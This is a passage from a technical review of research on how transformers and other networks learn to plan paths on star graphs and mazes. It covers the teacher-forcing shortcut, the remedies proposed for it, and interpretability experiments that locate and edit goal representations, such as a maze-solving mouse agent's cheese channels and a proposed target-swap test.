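```
      ┌──→ A1 ──→ A2 ──→ A3 ──→ A4
      ├──→ B1 ──→ B2 ──→ B3 ──→ B4
  S ──┼──→ C1 ──→ C2 ──→ C3 ──→ C4
      ├──→ D1 ──→ D2 ──→ D3 ──→ D4
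      └──→ E1 ──→ E2 ──→ E3 ──→ E4
```

(In the real task the labels are random numbers, so a node's name says nothing about its arm.)

Standard training shows the network the correct path so far and asks for the next node, whatever the network would have written itself. This is called *teacher forcing*. If the target is C4, one path gives four predictions:

| Correct path so far | Next node | Information needed |
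|---|---|---|
| S | C1 | the target and all the edges of its arm |
| S, C1 | C2 | the edge C1 → C2 |
| S, C1, C2 | C3 | the edge C2 → C3 |
| S, C1, C2, C3 | C4 | the edge C3 → C4 |

A network can get the lower three rows right without the target by looking up the edge that leaves the last node. Five edges leave S, so there the network guesses. It predicts 80% of the nodes in the table correctly during training, but when it generates the path on its own, it writes the correct path only 20% of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this rule the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its coach.

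### Guessing at one in five

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 graphs of this shape: a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained transformer GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent network without attention.

| Network | Correct paths, standard training | Follows a given arm to its end | Correct paths, written backward | Correct paths, trained without revealed prefixes |
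|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 19.1% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 19.4% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Mamba | 20.2% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0% |

With two arms, standard training gave about 49%, and with ten arms 8% to 10%, so accuracy stayed close to chance throughout.

For the second column of percentages, the researchers put a random neighbour of the centre into the path and let the networks continue. If the target is C4 and the path begins S, B1, the networks write B2, B3, B4. In training the last node was always the target, so they could have predicted it equally well by copying the target from the prompt, but they followed the edges instead. The early maze transformers, by contrast, tended to finish on the target, even if they had to go through a wall.

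The networks did fit their training graphs, including the first node, which means they memorised that node. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, explains why this is easy to do without learning to use the target. His formula gives about 5 × 10⁴¹ combinations of a labelled five-arm graph and a target, so a training set almost never contains the same graph with two different targets. The network can therefore link the answer to any accidental feature of the graph, and no training example rules this out.

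### Why the first node is hard to learn

The first node is hard to learn even without the shortcut. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 Large on the first node alone, which leaves no prefix to exploit, it still scored 18.9%. The shortcut does harm because the model can use it to predict the rest of the path, which could otherwise have helped it learn the first node.

To find C1, the network has to go back from C4 to C3, from C3 to C2 and from C2 to C1. If it gets only two of these steps right, its answer is still wrong and it gets no credit. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the search for the right combination of operations therefore grows exponentially with the length of the arm. With ten candidate operations per step, only one of 1,000 combinations would work here. They concede that the argument fails if the learner tends to repeat one operation, which is all that a star graph requires.

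Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured where learning fails when only the first node counts and all arms in training have the same length. An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch learned the task with three nodes per arm after the centre, and failed with four. This agrees with the earlier complete failure, since the shortest arms Bachmann and Nagarajan used have four nodes after the centre, although the paper presents it as a contradiction. In the failed five-arm case, the target's arm received 20% of the attention on edges, which is its share if attention is spread evenly. Where the network succeeded with three or more arms, the share was well above that.

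Larger models got only a little further. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached arms of five nodes, and GPT-5.4, which the researchers could prompt but not fine-tune, reached seven without writing out any reasoning. A model counts as reaching a length if it is detectably better than chance for at least one number of arms. Models trained on five-node arms could handle up to eight nodes, although training directly on six, seven or eight failed. On arms longer than those in training, their wrong answers were mostly nodes further along the correct arm. In these cases the target did guide the answer, but the search back from it stopped too early.

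The tree network studied by Brinkmann and colleagues also trained on correct prefixes, yet it learned to search back from the target, probably because its trees fork at many depths. At a fork just above the target, the network can't choose the right branch by following edges alone, but it can by searching back one or two steps from the target. Longer searches can then build on these short ones. A star graph forks only at its center, so the network has to learn the longest search without shorter ones to build on. Varied distances may also help explain why the networks of Saparov and colleagues learned star graphs when trained to predict only the next node. Those networks had no causal mask and trained on stars with arms of many lengths.

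The difficulty also depends on whether the network has memorised the graph or must read it from the prompt. Noroozizadeh and colleagues had networks memorise large stars with arms of six to ten steps, and next-token training succeeded even when only the first node counted. Next-token training alone therefore does not explain the failure here, which happens because the network has to assemble the arm anew from each prompt.

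### Starting from the target

The simplest remedy is to have the network write the path backward: C4, C3, C2, C1, S. The network copies the target as its first node and then needs one edge lookup for each remaining node, since each node has only one edge leading into it. All three networks reached at least 99% on the five-arm graph this way. The shortcut is still available, but it now follows the correct arm because the path starts on that arm.

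Xu and colleagues found the same when they let models write out the backward search before answering. The models then handled arms of 20 steps after just 20 training updates.

Diffusion language models can learn to work backwards from the target without being instructed to. They start with every node of the answer hidden and fill the nodes in over several rounds, in any order. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) recorded which nodes such a model filled in first on 20,000 test graphs, and found that it worked from the target back to the centre. As the graphs grew, it needed far fewer training examples than a next-token model. This advantage disappeared when both models had to output only the first node, because it had come from leaving that hard decision until last, when one edge lookup was enough. Diffusion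 models do not always learn this order, though. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy on five-arm graphs, but also runs that stagnate depending on the initial weights.

The next-token models of Trainin and colleagues did learn the forward task on smaller graphs. These models saw new graphs throughout training, up to 50 million, and their training loss covered the prompt as well as the path. Such differences in training make results hard to compare across studies. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used only the original 200,000 graphs and attributes the lower scores of two rival methods in its tests to the lack of new graphs during training.

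### Easier versions of the same decision

Other remedies keep the forward order but change the training task. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the revealed path with dummy tokens, so that the network had to predict all the nodes from the prompt alone. The target, C4, is then the easiest node to predict, followed by C3, which is one step back from it, then C2 and C1. GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes first and ended at 99.0% accuracy. The two networks trained from scratch could not fit even their training data, and GPT-2 Large also failed on graphs with two arms of 20 nodes each, counting the centre.

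To encourage models to use the target, Frydenlund (2024) added copies of each training graph with different targets, so that a feature of the graph alone could no longer predict the answer. Adding one copy per graph raised the share of successful runs on five-arm graphs from 18% to 100% for a model without a causal mask that was trained to fill in hidden path nodes. Models with a causal mask that generated the path node by node overfitted less but still did not learn the task.

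They also failed when he moved the start and target in front of the edge list, which lets every edge position attend to the target. When the edges of each arm were kept together and in order, the same change made all runs succeed. But a network can solve that version without tracing anything, by jumping back a fixed number of positions from the end of the arm.

Five months later, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got models with a causal mask to learn the task in several ways:

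- hiding or replacing some of the revealed path nodes;
- asking for all the remaining nodes of the path at each step, ranked by how soon they come;
- naming any node on the arm as the target, not just its end;
- mixing arms of different lengths;
- training on trees with many forks and testing on stars.

All of these methods give the network decisions that need fewer steps back from the target. For example, if the target is C2, C1 is one step away. Several methods work without blocking the edge-following shortcut, so blocking it is not necessary. This supports the explanation for why trees are easier, though none of the methods kept working as arms became longer or more numerous. Success also depended on the setting. Varying the target worked in only 3 of 20 runs with fixed training data, a larger set of node labels and the target after the edges, as in the original task.

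Frydenlund concludes that the difficult part is reconstructing the arm rather than planning. In one experiment, the network first had to list the first node of every arm together with that arm's end. It learned which nodes were first nodes and which were ends, but learned to pair them in only 4 of 80 runs. This task involves no choice of route, but it requires the same search back from an end to a first node that the network needs in order to use the target in the prompt. Whether to call this search planning is largely a matter of terminology.

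### Multi-step prediction on mazes

Mazes have more than one fork, so the star graph's failure may not carry over to them. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, Kitouni et al., 2024) compares two training objectives on loop-free mazes from the same library used for the early maze transformers. The first is next-token prediction. The second hides a random part of the sequence, from almost none of it to almost all of it, and trains the model to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones. The model must therefore sometimes predict cells many steps ahead, or earlier cells from later ones.

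The networks had 8 million parameters and trained on 100,000 mazes of each size. These are the shares of new mazes for which they wrote the whole path correctly:

| Maze size | Next-token prediction | Random hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10×10 | 45.2% | 100% |
| 15×15 | 24.4% | 100% |
| 20×20 | 20.6% | 100% |
| 30×30 | 18.8% | 93.8% |

Both networks wrote their answers one cell at a time, from the start to the target. The second network had to choose its first step before writing the rest of the path, unlike the diffusion models on star graphs. It must have learned during training to work out the direction internally.

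On another kind of 30×30 maze, with blocked cells and often several shortest routes, a network trained with the second objective scored 85.5%. Published results for next-token training on the same mazes were 13.3% for a network almost twice as large and 70.2% for a 175-million-parameter network that also learned to write out the steps of an A* search.

On the loop-free mazes, the two networks differed in architecture as well as objective. The hidden-token network had an encoder, which normally has no causal mask. Nolte and colleagues left the encoder out of the next-token network because next-token training worked better without it on 10×10 mazes. The encoder alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, although it may help the hidden-token objective in particular.

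The amount of data probably also matters. The next-token network saw the same mazes up to 3,000 times and overfitted, while hiding different tokens on each pass turns one maze into many problems. Stan and Terry, trained by next-token prediction on other data, solved around 95% of their smaller mazes, so that objective does not always prevent a maze network from using the target.

The errors do resemble those on star graphs in how early they begin. On 10×10 mazes, the next-token network placed 46.0% of cells correctly and got 45.2% of paths entirely right. If every maze counts equally in both figures, the failed paths had only about 1.5% of their cells in the right place. They must have gone wrong almost at once, either by setting off in the wrong direction (jirpy's first steps were also poor on mazes larger than those it was trained on) or by skipping or repeating an early cell, which shifts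 all the later ones. Nolte and colleagues also saw paths that crossed walls or ended nowhere near the target.

### Where the attention goes

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examine the target itself most closely, in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. They trained the same eight-layer transformer in two ways on a million five-arm graphs. One version predicted the next token, and the other predicted the next three, using extra outputs that were ignored at test time. The researchers then averaged the attention over all heads and 544 test graphs at the step where the network chooses an arm.

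| | Next token | Next three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training graphs | 97% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new graphs | 20% | 100% |
| Attends mainly to | the start, in layers 7 and 8 | the target, in layers 3 and 4 |

A network that picks any neighbour of the start has to find the start's edges but does not have to use the target. The next-token version's attention is consistent with this strategy.

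To explain the difference, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a star graph with two short arms, S → A1 → A2 and S → B1 → B2. The prompt ends with the target and then the start, so when the target is B2, the last two tokens are B2 and S. The network must output B1 and then B2.

To predict two tokens ahead, the network must also output B2 while it is still at S. In the simplified model, the extra output for this reads directly from layer 1. B2 is always one position back, so layer 1 learns to attend to the previous position. The same rule is useful in the edge list, where it attaches B1 to the B2 that follows it in the edge B1 → B2. Layer 2 can then find B2 among the edges and retrieve B1.

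When the model is trained only on next-token prediction, layer 1 learns only through layer 2, which at first averages over all positions. The position just before S holds the target and never the answer, B1, which occurs somewhere in the edge list. Training therefore lowers the attention to the target's position.

The analysis shows how an objective can push attention towards the target or away from it, but its setup is much simplified. It trains the two layers one after the other, whereas ordinary multi-token models have their extra outputs above all the layers. The arms are also so short that the answer is the node before the target, a case that Bachmann and Nagarajan expect next-token training to learn easily. Predicting several tokens has benefits beyond blocking the shortcut. On binary trees, where every step requires a choice, next-token models began to learn, but predicting several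 tokens still worked better in most settings.

The comparison of the two eight-layer networks is more persuasive than the theory. They had the same architecture and the same kind of data, and both had the target in the prompt, where heads in every layer could attend to it. Because their training objectives differed, the target determined the decisive step in one network but had no useful effect on that step in the other.

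We can conclude from chance accuracy only that the target has no useful effect on the network's guess. The network might ignore the target, or its guess might change with the target in some meaningless way left over from memorising the training graphs. Swapping C4 for B4 in the prompt and checking whether the first node changes would distinguish these cases. For the successful network, the evidence is still only an attention pattern and correct answers. Huang and colleagues did not replace the information its attention heads retrieve from the target in layers 3 and 4, so it is not known whether doing so would make the network enter the other arm.

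## Testing a goal by changing it inside the network

Attention patterns and correct answers don't show whether a network's path depends on a particular internal record of the target. A more direct test is to change the record and see whether the path changes. The clearest success so far is in a convolutional network, a type designed for images, not a transformer. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) redirected a maze-solving agent by changing one activation out of 32,768.

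### The cheese channels

The agent is a simulated mouse that looks for cheese. It starts in the bottom left corner, receives a picture of the whole maze at every step, and picks a move without memory of earlier steps. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. Other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the cheese, and had always placed the cheese in the 5×5 region at the top right.

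When the cheese is not in the top right, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead. Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the path distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. Only the path distance should matter to an agent that maximised its reward.

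The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly lines up with the picture of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 that have positive values where the cheese is. To test these 11, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the mouse's most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, but not only through it. A different cheese location often calls for the same move at the fork, so an unchanged move isn't necessarily a failure.

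To redirect the mouse, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the point on the grid that corresponds to the chosen cell. In several of their examples, the mouse goes to that cell and ignores the real cheese. For a broader measure, they removed the cheese, targeted every open cell in turn, and calculated the *normalised path probability*,

P = (π₁ · π₂ · … · πₙ)^(1/n),

where πᵢ is the probability of the i-th move on the direct path to the cell. On 13×13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

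Mini and colleagues report P, which describes a typical single move, rather than the share of runs that reached the chosen cell. If every move had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without error about 1.3% of the time. The real rate of arrival could be much higher, because the average mixes easy and hard cells and because the mouse can also arrive after a pause or a detour.

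P falls as the chosen cell gets farther from the path between the start and the top right corner, and as mazes get larger. The unedited mouse rarely visits cells far from that path either, and the edit raised P at every distance. An earlier post about the project, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023), describes the method as reliable for cells in the upper right and less so elsewhere. Moving the real cheese to a cell worked better than editing all 11 channels, so Mini and colleagues conclude that other parts of the network also track the cheese. The edit may also be a poor imitation of the activations that real cheese produces.

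A commenter on the post asked why the team considered channel 55 part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, and not just its belief about where the cheese is. A reply argued that the motivation is only the part of the computation that draws the mouse to the place the channel marks, so changing the belief changes the motivation. The channels at least partly meet this report's definition of a goal representation. The commenter's distinction still matters for editing, because moving the positive value changes where the mouse goes to find cheese but doesn't make it look for anything else.

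Another of the team's edits fits the belief interpretation. They subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese, often behaving as it did when there was none. Adding the vector had no effect, as one would expect if the network already represented the cheese as present.

### Cheese in a picture and a target in a prompt

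Training gives the mouse a general tendency to go to the cheese, and gives the maze transformers a general tendency to go to the cell between the target markers. In both cases, the input determines which cell that is. But three differences make it hard to apply the mouse's result to the transformers.

The mouse network's channels are laid out like the maze, so an experimenter can mark any cell by hand. A transformer's vector for the target has no such layout, so to insert a new target, the experimenter needs a vector from a run with that target or a direction estimated from many such runs.

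Reward training also taught the mouse to head for the top right corner. The cheese was always near that corner during training, so going there earned reward even when the mouse did not track the cheese itself. An edit meant to send the mouse elsewhere has to overcome this tendency. The maze library does not favour any region when placing targets, so training on its mazes should not give a transformer a similar preference.

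An edit in a maze transformer has to overcome the old target, which remains in the prompt. Mini and colleagues avoided this conflict in their main measurements by removing the cheese, so those measurements show how well an edit can supply a goal rather than replace one.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes a similar case in robot-control models that follow written instructions. The researchers replaced the instruction with the same number of filler words, then edited one layer using activations from runs with the real instruction. This restored the choice of task in four models. However, the activations came from the same scene, and the edit supplied a missing goal, which is easier than overriding one still in the input.

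### Goal probes and goal weights in a Craftax agent

The Craftax agent in *Searching for Goals* is a transformer, like the maze transformers, but it learned from reward, as the mouse did. Probes on its activations predicted its likely goals no better than probes on its raw observations, and steering the agent with the probes' directions failed.

The baseline matters because an observer can often predict an agent's goal from its situation. If an agent is hungry and standing next to a cow, an observer can guess what it will do next without knowing anything about its internals. A probe can predict the goal in the same way, using any copy of the observation that remains in the activations. High accuracy may therefore only show that the goal is predictable from the situation.

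The study concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals, but the comparison alone can't establish this. A network computes its activations from its inputs, so it can make information about a goal easier to read but can't add to it. If a linear probe can already read the goal from the input, the two probes would score alike whether or not the agent had a goal representation. The failed steering is better evidence, although it only rules out control through the directions that these linear probes found.

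The author had more success with the agent's weights. The procedure had three steps:

1. Train the agent further on a different reward, such as one only for killing cows, while penalising changes to the weights.
2. Find the weights that changed most.
3. Copy only those weights into the original agent.

Copying 500 to 50,000 of the retrained agent's roughly five million weights (0.01% to 1%) into the original agent was enough for it to do as well on the new reward as the retrained one. With the top 1% of weights from the agent retrained for each task, the original agent crafted torches, built bridges across water or hunted cows.

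Copying the weights changes the agent's behaviour far more than the steering did, but the copied weights come from an agent that has already learned to pursue the new objective. The experiment therefore shows that a small change to the weights can be enough to change the behaviour, not that the original agent had a goal setting to adjust. The penalty on changes may also have helped confine the learning to a few weights. The author calls the result inconclusive and suggests that the copied weights may strengthen immediate reactions, such as approaching a nearby cow, without involving any long-term planning. Each set of weights is also tied to one objective. A network that follows a new target in every prompt must be able to change its target without changing its weights, so in maze transformers it makes sense to look for the target in the activations.

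### When a probe finds a step that the network does not use

A probe can beat the raw-input baseline and still identify the wrong mechanism. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show this for a task with a known formula. They trained ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The position D counts digits from the right, starting at zero, and the answer is

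y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B. For N = 500, B = 7 and D = 2, the steps are 7² = 49, then 500/49 ≈ 10.2, which rounds down to 10, and finally 10 mod 7 = 3.

Across three training runs, the networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on new combinations of number and base. Linear probes found every step of the formula in the activations. The table shows how much of each quantity's variation the probes explained (R², where 1 is perfect), and how much a linear model explained when given N, B and D directly.

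| Quantity | Best position | Probe on activations | Raw N, B and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | the D digit | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / B^D | the D digit | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N / B^D⌋ | the D digit | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| the answer | the output | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Darade and Thorat tested whether the network computes the first three quantities at the D digit and sends the result to the output. They changed only what the output positions read from the D digit, taking the replacement from a second prompt that differed in exactly one of the three inputs. If the output received N/B^D from the D digit, a replacement from a prompt with a different N should change the answer.

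That replacement never did, and neither did one from a prompt with a different B. When only D differed, the network gave the second prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases. The output positions therefore use D from this position, but none of the three intermediate quantities. A separate search for the most important connections found that N, B and D reach the output mostly by different routes.

Darade and Thorat's result applies only to the route they tested, which is the one the probes pointed to. They do not rule out that the network carries out the formula elsewhere. It might do so at the output positions, which they did not analyse in detail.

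Probes recovered the intermediate quantities well even from untrained networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training. For the two quotients, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one. A linear model on the raw inputs doesn't reveal this because even random layers produce nonlinear combinations of their inputs, which a probe can use.

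The same could happen with a target probe in a maze transformer. The path-start marker itself contains no information about the target, but attention heads with random weights also read from many earlier positions, so some trace of the target will reach the marker even in an untrained network. A probe there could therefore succeed without reflecting anything the network learned, so it needs to be compared with an untrained network as well as with the raw input. Even if a probe at the marker could also decode the distance to the target or the first turn, the network might not use either quantity when it writes the path. Testing this would require replacements that differ in only one respect, as in the digit experiment.

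### Edits to goals in other navigating transformers

No published experiment appears to have replaced the target inside a transformer trained on mazes. Spies and colleagues edited connections instead. Sheshadri and colleagues patched activations between prompts with different targets, but they did this in a tree network and scored only one fork.

In the taxi model that Beckmann and colleagues studied, setting the goal compass makes the taxi drive in a chosen direction but doesn't give it a particular intersection to stop at. The model uses a separate feature, which is active at the destination, to decide when to stop. When the researchers added this feature at 400 points far from the goal, stopping became the model's first choice in 98.3% of cases, while a random change of the same size never had this effect. A network can thus use the destination both to choose a direction and to recognise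 arrival, and an edit can affect one use without affecting the other.

The researchers also replaced the network's representation of the taxi's position. They averaged the activations for each intersection, then subtracted the vector for the taxi's real position and added the vector for another intersection next to the goal. In 93.0% of 200 test cases, the taxi's next move was the one that leads to the goal from the new position. With vectors for random intersections, this happened in 8.0% of cases. The same method could replace the representation of a target.

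Arghal, Chen and colleagues came closer to a target swap in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), but they used a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. They gave it small grids with walls and asked for one move at a time. They then replaced activations with those from a grid where either the goal or the agent was in a different position. They used only pairs of grids that had no best move in common and for which the unedited model chose a best move on both grids.

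In 456 attempts, replacing activations in a single layer never changed the move. Replacing them in all layers at once changed it, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. The move stayed the same in 144 control cases where the best move should not have changed.

Neither of the successful edits isolates a goal. Replacing the grid tokens in every layer is nearly the same as editing the prompt, and replacing the last token in every layer can copy the other prompt's answer. The failed edits are also hard to interpret. Arghal and colleagues think the information is spread across layers, but later tokens may also have received the goal information before the edited layer, as they do in the tree network of Brinkmann and colleagues.

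### A proposed target swap

The following experiment is a proposal, not a published study. It could use Stan or Terry. Stan has trouble with long prompts, but replacing a target doesn't make the prompt longer.

The maze and the origin stay the same, and two targets lie on different branches of a fork. In the nine-cell maze, the origin is (0,0), the prompt names (2,1), and the replacement is (2,2):

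```
(0,0)──(0,1)──(0,2)
         │      │
(1,0)──(1,1)  (1,2)
  │             │
(2,0)──(2,1)  (2,2)
 old           new
```

This pair is useful because (2,2) lies mostly below the fork at (0,1), but the path to it starts by going right. A network that used only the compass direction to (2,2) would probably go down.

The experiment would go as follows:

1. Keep only mazes that the network solves for both targets without an edit.
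2. Run the prompt that names (2,2), the *donor*, and save its activations.
3. Run the prompt that names (2,1) and replace its activations with the donor's, at a chosen layer and position.
4. Repeat the replacement at every step of the path, with a donor run that has written the same cells so far.
5. Compare the complete path with the one the network writes when the prompt names (2,2).
6. Repeat everything with the two targets exchanged, in case the edit simply favours one branch.

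The choice of positions determines what the experiment can show. The causal mask makes the two runs identical up to position 38, so replacing the activations at every position from 39 onward at any one layer is certain to reproduce the donor run exactly. That result shows nothing about where the network represents the target. Smaller edits are informative, such as replacing only the target token, the three positions from the target to the path-start marker, or the current cell of the path.

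Three kinds of donor would separate the target from everything else in the activations:

| Donor's maze | Donor's target | Expected path if the edit carries only the target |
|---|---|---|
| same | new | to the new target |
| different | old | unchanged |
| different | new | to the new target, through the original maze |

The strongest evidence comes from a donor run on a different maze with the new target, as long as the correct next cell in that maze differs from the one in the original maze. A random change of the same size should serve as a control for damage.

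These are the main possible outcomes in the nine-cell maze:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Valid path to the new target | (0,0) (0,1) (0,2) (1,2) (2,2), stop |
| Only the first turn changes | (0,0) (0,1) (0,2) (1,2) (2,2), no stop |
| Only the ending changes | (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,0) (2,0) (2,1), no stop |
| Jump through a wall | (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,2) (2,2), stop |
| No change | (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,0) (2,0) (2,1), stop |

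The strongest of the four tests is retargeting, in which activations copied from a run on a different maze make the network produce a valid path to the new target. If a network passed this test, the edited activations would be a goal representation. Passing would not show that the network searches for the path, because a network that looked up the next step in a learned table would also pass.

If only the first turn changes, the edited activations may affect the choice at the fork while the network still checks for arrival using the old target, or the edit may have carried over the turn itself rather than the target. In the nine-cell maze, this outcome is hard to distinguish from a success, because the right-hand branch has no further forks and any network that enters it will reach (2,2) by following the corridor. Larger mazes with a second fork on the new branch would show whether the new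 target also guides later choices.

If only the ending changes, the edited activations help the network detect arrival but do not guide its route. One would expect this result from editing only the information that hallway's head 0 seems to use, or only the taxi's arrival feature.

A jump through a wall would mean that the new target attracts the path without the network finding a legal route to it. The network solves this maze when the prompt names (2,2), so an inability to find the route could not by itself explain the jump. A likely cause would be a conflict between two copies of the target, with the old one determining the turn at the fork and the new one determining later moves.

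The experiment would be least informative if the edit didn't change the path. The network might not use the edited activations, it might have used the target before the edited layer, or it might still be using an unedited copy elsewhere. Extending the edit to more positions and starting it at earlier layers would distinguish these cases. Replacing everything from position 39 onward must redirect the path, so the experimenter can start with that edit and reduce it to the smallest one that still redirects the path.
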